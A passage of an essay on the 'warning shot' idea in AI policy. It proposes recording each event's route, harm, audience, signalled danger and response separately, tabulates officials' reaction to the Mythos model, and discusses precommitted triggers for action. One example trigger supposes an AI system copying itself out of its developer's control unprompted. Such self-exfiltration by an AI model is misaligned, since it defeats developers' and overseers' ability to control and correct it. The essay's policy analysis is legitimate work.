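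A commenter on Elmore's post suggested hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", meaning moments when policymakers and the public are unusually attentive for whatever reason. The commenter would keep policy proposals ready for such a moment, build relationships before they are needed, and avoid using up credibility too early. Elmore agreed but replied that nobody can use a window unless others have already done the slow work of persuasion.

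The new phrase is better for planning because a window can open without a disaster. But it can't replace "warning shot" everywhere, because the appointment of a sympathetic minister can also open a window, and that is no evidence that AI is dangerous.

### Recording five things separately

Many of these disputes arise because people use one term for several facts. They could instead record separately how an event got attention, what harm it did, which danger it pointed to, who noticed and what they did about it. The table lists these facts for Anthropic's Mythos model, which alarmed American officials in April 2026.

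| What to record | Mythos |
|---|---|
| Route | Capability demonstration |
| Harm | None that the officials were reacting to |
| Audience | Financial regulators and security officials, including the heads of the NSA and the CIA |
| Danger signalled | Hackers using AI against banks and government networks |
| Response | A voluntary testing scheme, and export controls that lasted two weeks |

Someone who only heard that Mythos was a warning shot might not realise that there had been no disaster, or that the officials were worried about misuse. A forecaster who wants a narrow definition can still select events by the harm they did, and a historian can include the other events too.

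Gwern objects that people can always decide an event wasn't a warning. To answer this objection, they would have to agree in advance what would count, as a commenter on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposed, rather than make a record afterwards. For example, a parliamentary committee could promise to hold a hearing within 30 days if a government institute confirmed that an AI system had copied itself out of its developer's control without being told to.

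This wouldn't work for every event. Officials might feel free to ignore anything not on their list, and the wording would be difficult, as the Forecasting Research Institute found. A hearing is also a modest promise, but it is hard to hold anyone to a vague one. Dario Amodei said that much more significant action on AI would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". By September 2026 he was calling for companies to slow down, so he had presumably seen enough. Nobody else could have said when his condition had been met, because he hadn't specified what that evidence would be.
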